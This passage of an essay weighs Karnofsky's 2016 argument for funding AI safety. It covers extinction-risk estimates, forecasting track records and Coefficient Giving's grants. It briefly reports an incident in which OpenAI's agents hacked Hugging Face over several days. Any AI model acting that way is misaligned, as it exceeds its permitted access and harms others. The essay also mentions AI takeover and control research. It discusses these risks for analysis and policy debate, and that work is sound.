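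Thorstad and Yetter-Chappell agree on most of the arithmetic but disagree about who has to argue for a probability estimate. Thorstad wants longtermists to justify their 1 percent figure, while Yetter-Chappell thinks a critic who rejects the conclusion has to defend a much smaller one.

A commenter on Yetter-Chappell's essay, Toby Crisford, suggested that both positions might be overconfident, since a very long future seems to require an extremely small risk in every later century. He then withdrew the objection because the risk only has to shrink gradually. Suppose it is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 in the one after, and so on. None of these figures sounds extreme, yet the expected number of centuries humanity survives has no upper limit. But that number grows very slowly. The next billion years add only about 58 centuries to it, so the expected size of the future is far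 from astronomical unless the population also grows.

### What carries over to 2016

Most of this dispute does not affect Karnofsky's 2016 argument, which did not rely on the distant future. Giving to AI safety can also compete with bed nets without assuming a time of perils. At Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, it matches GiveWell's charities if a catastrophe would prevent another 10 to 21 billion lives. Even with a permanent risk of 20 percent a century, humanity could expect four more centuries, or 40 billion lives at 10 billion a century.

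Karnofsky came close to the gambit when he wrote that he saw no solid justification for a probability below 10 percent. But he was estimating whether people will build transformative AI by 2036. That is a yes-or-no question rather than one detailed story among countless rivals, so the estimate does not have to start from a tiny probability.

Thorstad's warning about repeated use applies better to the later steps. A donor who has accepted a 10 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive may then assign "reasonable" chances to catastrophe, the field's success and the grant's contribution, with less evidence each time. Yetter-Chappell's exception is also relevant, because a grant that might prevent a catastrophe might also cause one. The stakes are then equally enormous on both sides, so a 1 percent chance that the grant helps does not establish that it has a high expected value.

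### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky himself asked how much evidence such a forecast needs in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He suggested that when people find a claim "too wild", they usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it improbable. For example, someone who says their startup will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from all the startups that didn't become the next Google. By then he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

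Karnofsky also gave a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in history. If there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries of human history in all, an average century has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. He pointed to signs that this century is not average. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. Even so, he thought a reasonable prior was about 1 in 1,000, and he accepted that he had to justify an estimate roughly a hundred times higher.

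The gap for the 2036 forecast is much smaller. A 2021 report by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, imagined a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort people have put in and that they have not yet succeeded. The method extends an old puzzle about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. In Laplace's classic solution, after *n* years of failure the chance of success within the next *m* years is

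*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Laplace's rule of succession implies that after 65 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 15 is 15/81, or about 19 percent. But the rule also gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for a difficult technology. Davidson's report put the chance of AGI by 2036 at between 1 and 18 percent, with a best guess of 8 percent.

Raising the probability from 8 percent to 10 percent takes evidence that increases the odds by about a quarter. Starting from 1 percent, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by 11, which is still modest compared with what the mugger would need. This is a better defence of the 10 percent figure than any in the 2016 posts, but it came five years later and from Karnofsky's own organisation, as he told his readers.

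However, he said one of his priors made him especially sceptical of forecasts that the AI he had in mind would arrive by 2036. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and he thought this AI might make it grow by 100 percent a year or more. A projection based on the much longer history of accelerating growth put the explosion in growth between 2043 and 2065, after the 20-year period he was considering.

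### Why forecasts of extinction are hard to check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, asked how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that AI has a particular chance of causing human extinction. Car insurers can count past accidents, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously.

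In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, spent months trying to change each other's minds about the risks from AI. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less.

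A forecaster's record on other questions does not show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second forecaster exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1 percent of questions, and by at most one percentage point. Telling them apart would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

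This gives some support to Karnofsky's 2016 remark that he could tell probabilities apart at around 10 percent, since ordinary forecasting tests people in that range. But nobody can test in the same way whether a grant has a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about public policy, where they think governments owe people an explanation for restricting their actions. They had no objection to private decision-makers using such forecasts, so their criticism was not aimed at foundations. They also thought that forecasts of AI milestones could be useful if the milestones were clearly defined. By that standard, Karnofsky was right to estimate the probability of a milestone, although "transformative AI" is a vague one.

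One reader objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument makes it hard to know whether restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, as they had claimed. Molly Hickman, who disclosed that she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique events are useful in general and can help with policy.

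### Transformative AI by 2036

Most people who forecast AI progress in the past two years underestimated it. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions, including his own, with results. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

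Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and then just slightly. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

One such leader, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, gave even odds to "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defines this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He thought it could arrive in roughly two years, and that full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Even if minimal AGI takes three times as long as he expected, a delay in line with the worst of Todd's company leaders, it would arrive several years before Karnofsky's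 window closes in May 2036.

Minimal AGI might not count as transformative straight away. Todd notes that AI has so far had no large effect on economic output or employment. Someone who had spread a 10 percent chance evenly over the 20 years, and had since learned only that transformative AI had not arrived, would now give about 5 percent for the remaining years. Legg's estimate is many times higher because of the test results. Karnofsky's "at least 10 percent" has held up best of all the claims he made in 2016.

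### The chance of catastrophe

The second step had weaker support from the start. In 2015 Karnofsky's organisation called Bostrom's account of how AI might escape human control "highly speculative". It still thought the problem would be hard to avoid, but its reasons came from reading and many informal conversations, and it said they "cannot be easily summarized".

People have since produced many probability estimates. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares their answers with those of an audience at Harvard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026)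 reports how 241 language models answered the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about much smaller disasters in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Who answered | What they were estimating | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% (median) |
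| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | About 10% |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from an AI takeover by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | About 50% (median) |
| AI experts, 2026 | An AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | An AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 70% (median) |

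The 62 and 70 percent figures are not evidence of a large risk of extinction, because a bad enough cyberattack would count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the same problem. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but losses of over $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic.

The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. The people at the Harvard event had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and their median was ten times that of the AI researchers. Critics suspect that the researchers who reply to surveys are unrepresentative too. Grace, who has run the researcher survey four times, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings. The language models learned from much of the same writing, so their errors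 are bound to be correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, all 241 together would be worth about two independent opinions.

Some of the people closest to the technology are very worried, and a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. The concern extends beyond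 safety specialists, as more than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor advised giving more weight to the superforecasters than to the AI experts, because skilled forecasters have usually made more accurate predictions than subject experts. Todd's results weaken that advice, since superforecasters did worst at predicting the speed of AI progress. But someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve can still be right about how dangerous it will be.

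None of the median estimates of extinction risk is small enough to make the danger itself Pascalian, but the choice between them still matters to a donor. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of catastrophes. On that assumption, the AI researchers' 5 percent risk implies a cost of $250 for each life saved among people alive today. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent implies about $3,300, slightly less than the cost per life saved of GiveWell's cheapest programme. Even the superforecasters' estimate would therefore justify the spending, provided that the money achieves what Greaves and MacAskill assumed.

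### Whether the work helps

That assumption was a judgement, and it is much harder to check than a forecast about test scores. If $1 billion lowered a 5 percent risk to 4.95 percent, nobody could see the difference.

People can at least check whether safety methods work on existing AI systems. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to understand what happens inside a neural network. Nobody has fully explained a large network, but researchers have had more success with narrower tools for monitoring models. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

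Karnofsky once worried that early technical work would be irrelevant by the time AI became powerful. Tools that help with today's models are some evidence against that. They are much weaker evidence that the research will prevent a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would probably involve a more capable system than any the tools have been used on.

The 272 experts rated 18 risks as more than 10 percent likely to be catastrophic. That number fell to five when they imagined that companies and governments had adopted practical precautions. But a donor can't buy most of those precautions directly.

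It is also hard to say what would have happened without the donors. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. Since the same companies create the danger and much of the protection, a funder has no obvious baseline for measuring its own contribution, whereas a funder of asteroid defence can estimate the risk if nobody acts and then subtract the effect of the defence.

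### Coefficient Giving's current position

Karnofsky's former organisation, Coefficient Giving, now spends on a scale that was hypothetical when Greaves and MacAskill wrote about it in 2021. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The organisation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

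The head of this grantmaking writes that it is urgent mainly because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and because other donors may soon bring much more money into the field, which will need organisations able to use it. Rapid progress, the spread of AI agents that write software and the revenue of AI companies led the writer to expect transformative AI sooner. The writer remains uncertain about the timing, and thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

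Coefficient Giving also makes decisions faster now. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million toward an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Irving. If transformative AI is close, a slow decision could waste the opportunity. But when fewer people examine a grant, the decision depends more on the judgement of a small circle, as it did in 2016.

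In its announcement, Coefficient Giving names achievements by the groups it funds. Redwood Research, for example, did early work on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy, and its chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Coefficient Giving does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is or how far the grants have reduced the risk. It treats the growth in spending as a sign that staff are finding more opportunities they like, but that doesn't show that the earlier grants worked. The organisation may not have a single estimate to give. In 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it said that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagreed.

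### What a correct forecast would prove

One event cannot confirm a probability of 10 percent, which is Karnofsky's main figure for transformative AI arriving by 2036. If it does arrive by then, that will favour his figure over a forecast of 1 percent by ten to one, but it will also favour a forecast of 50 percent over his by five to one.

Karnofsky's forecast has held up, and so has some of his reasoning about timing. He thought a few methods as general as deep learning might be enough, and the progress Todd describes came largely from general methods: bigger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets a model act as an agent. Karnofsky was also right to rely more on a few well-informed friends than on surveys, since AI researchers as a group expected much slower progress. That is one success for his advisers on a question about technology.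 It gives less support to their view that donors could do something useful, which was a different kind of judgement.

The arrival of transformative AI would not reveal the numbers he left out. A catastrophe would not show that the grants were bad bets, and if there is no catastrophe, the danger may never have been great.
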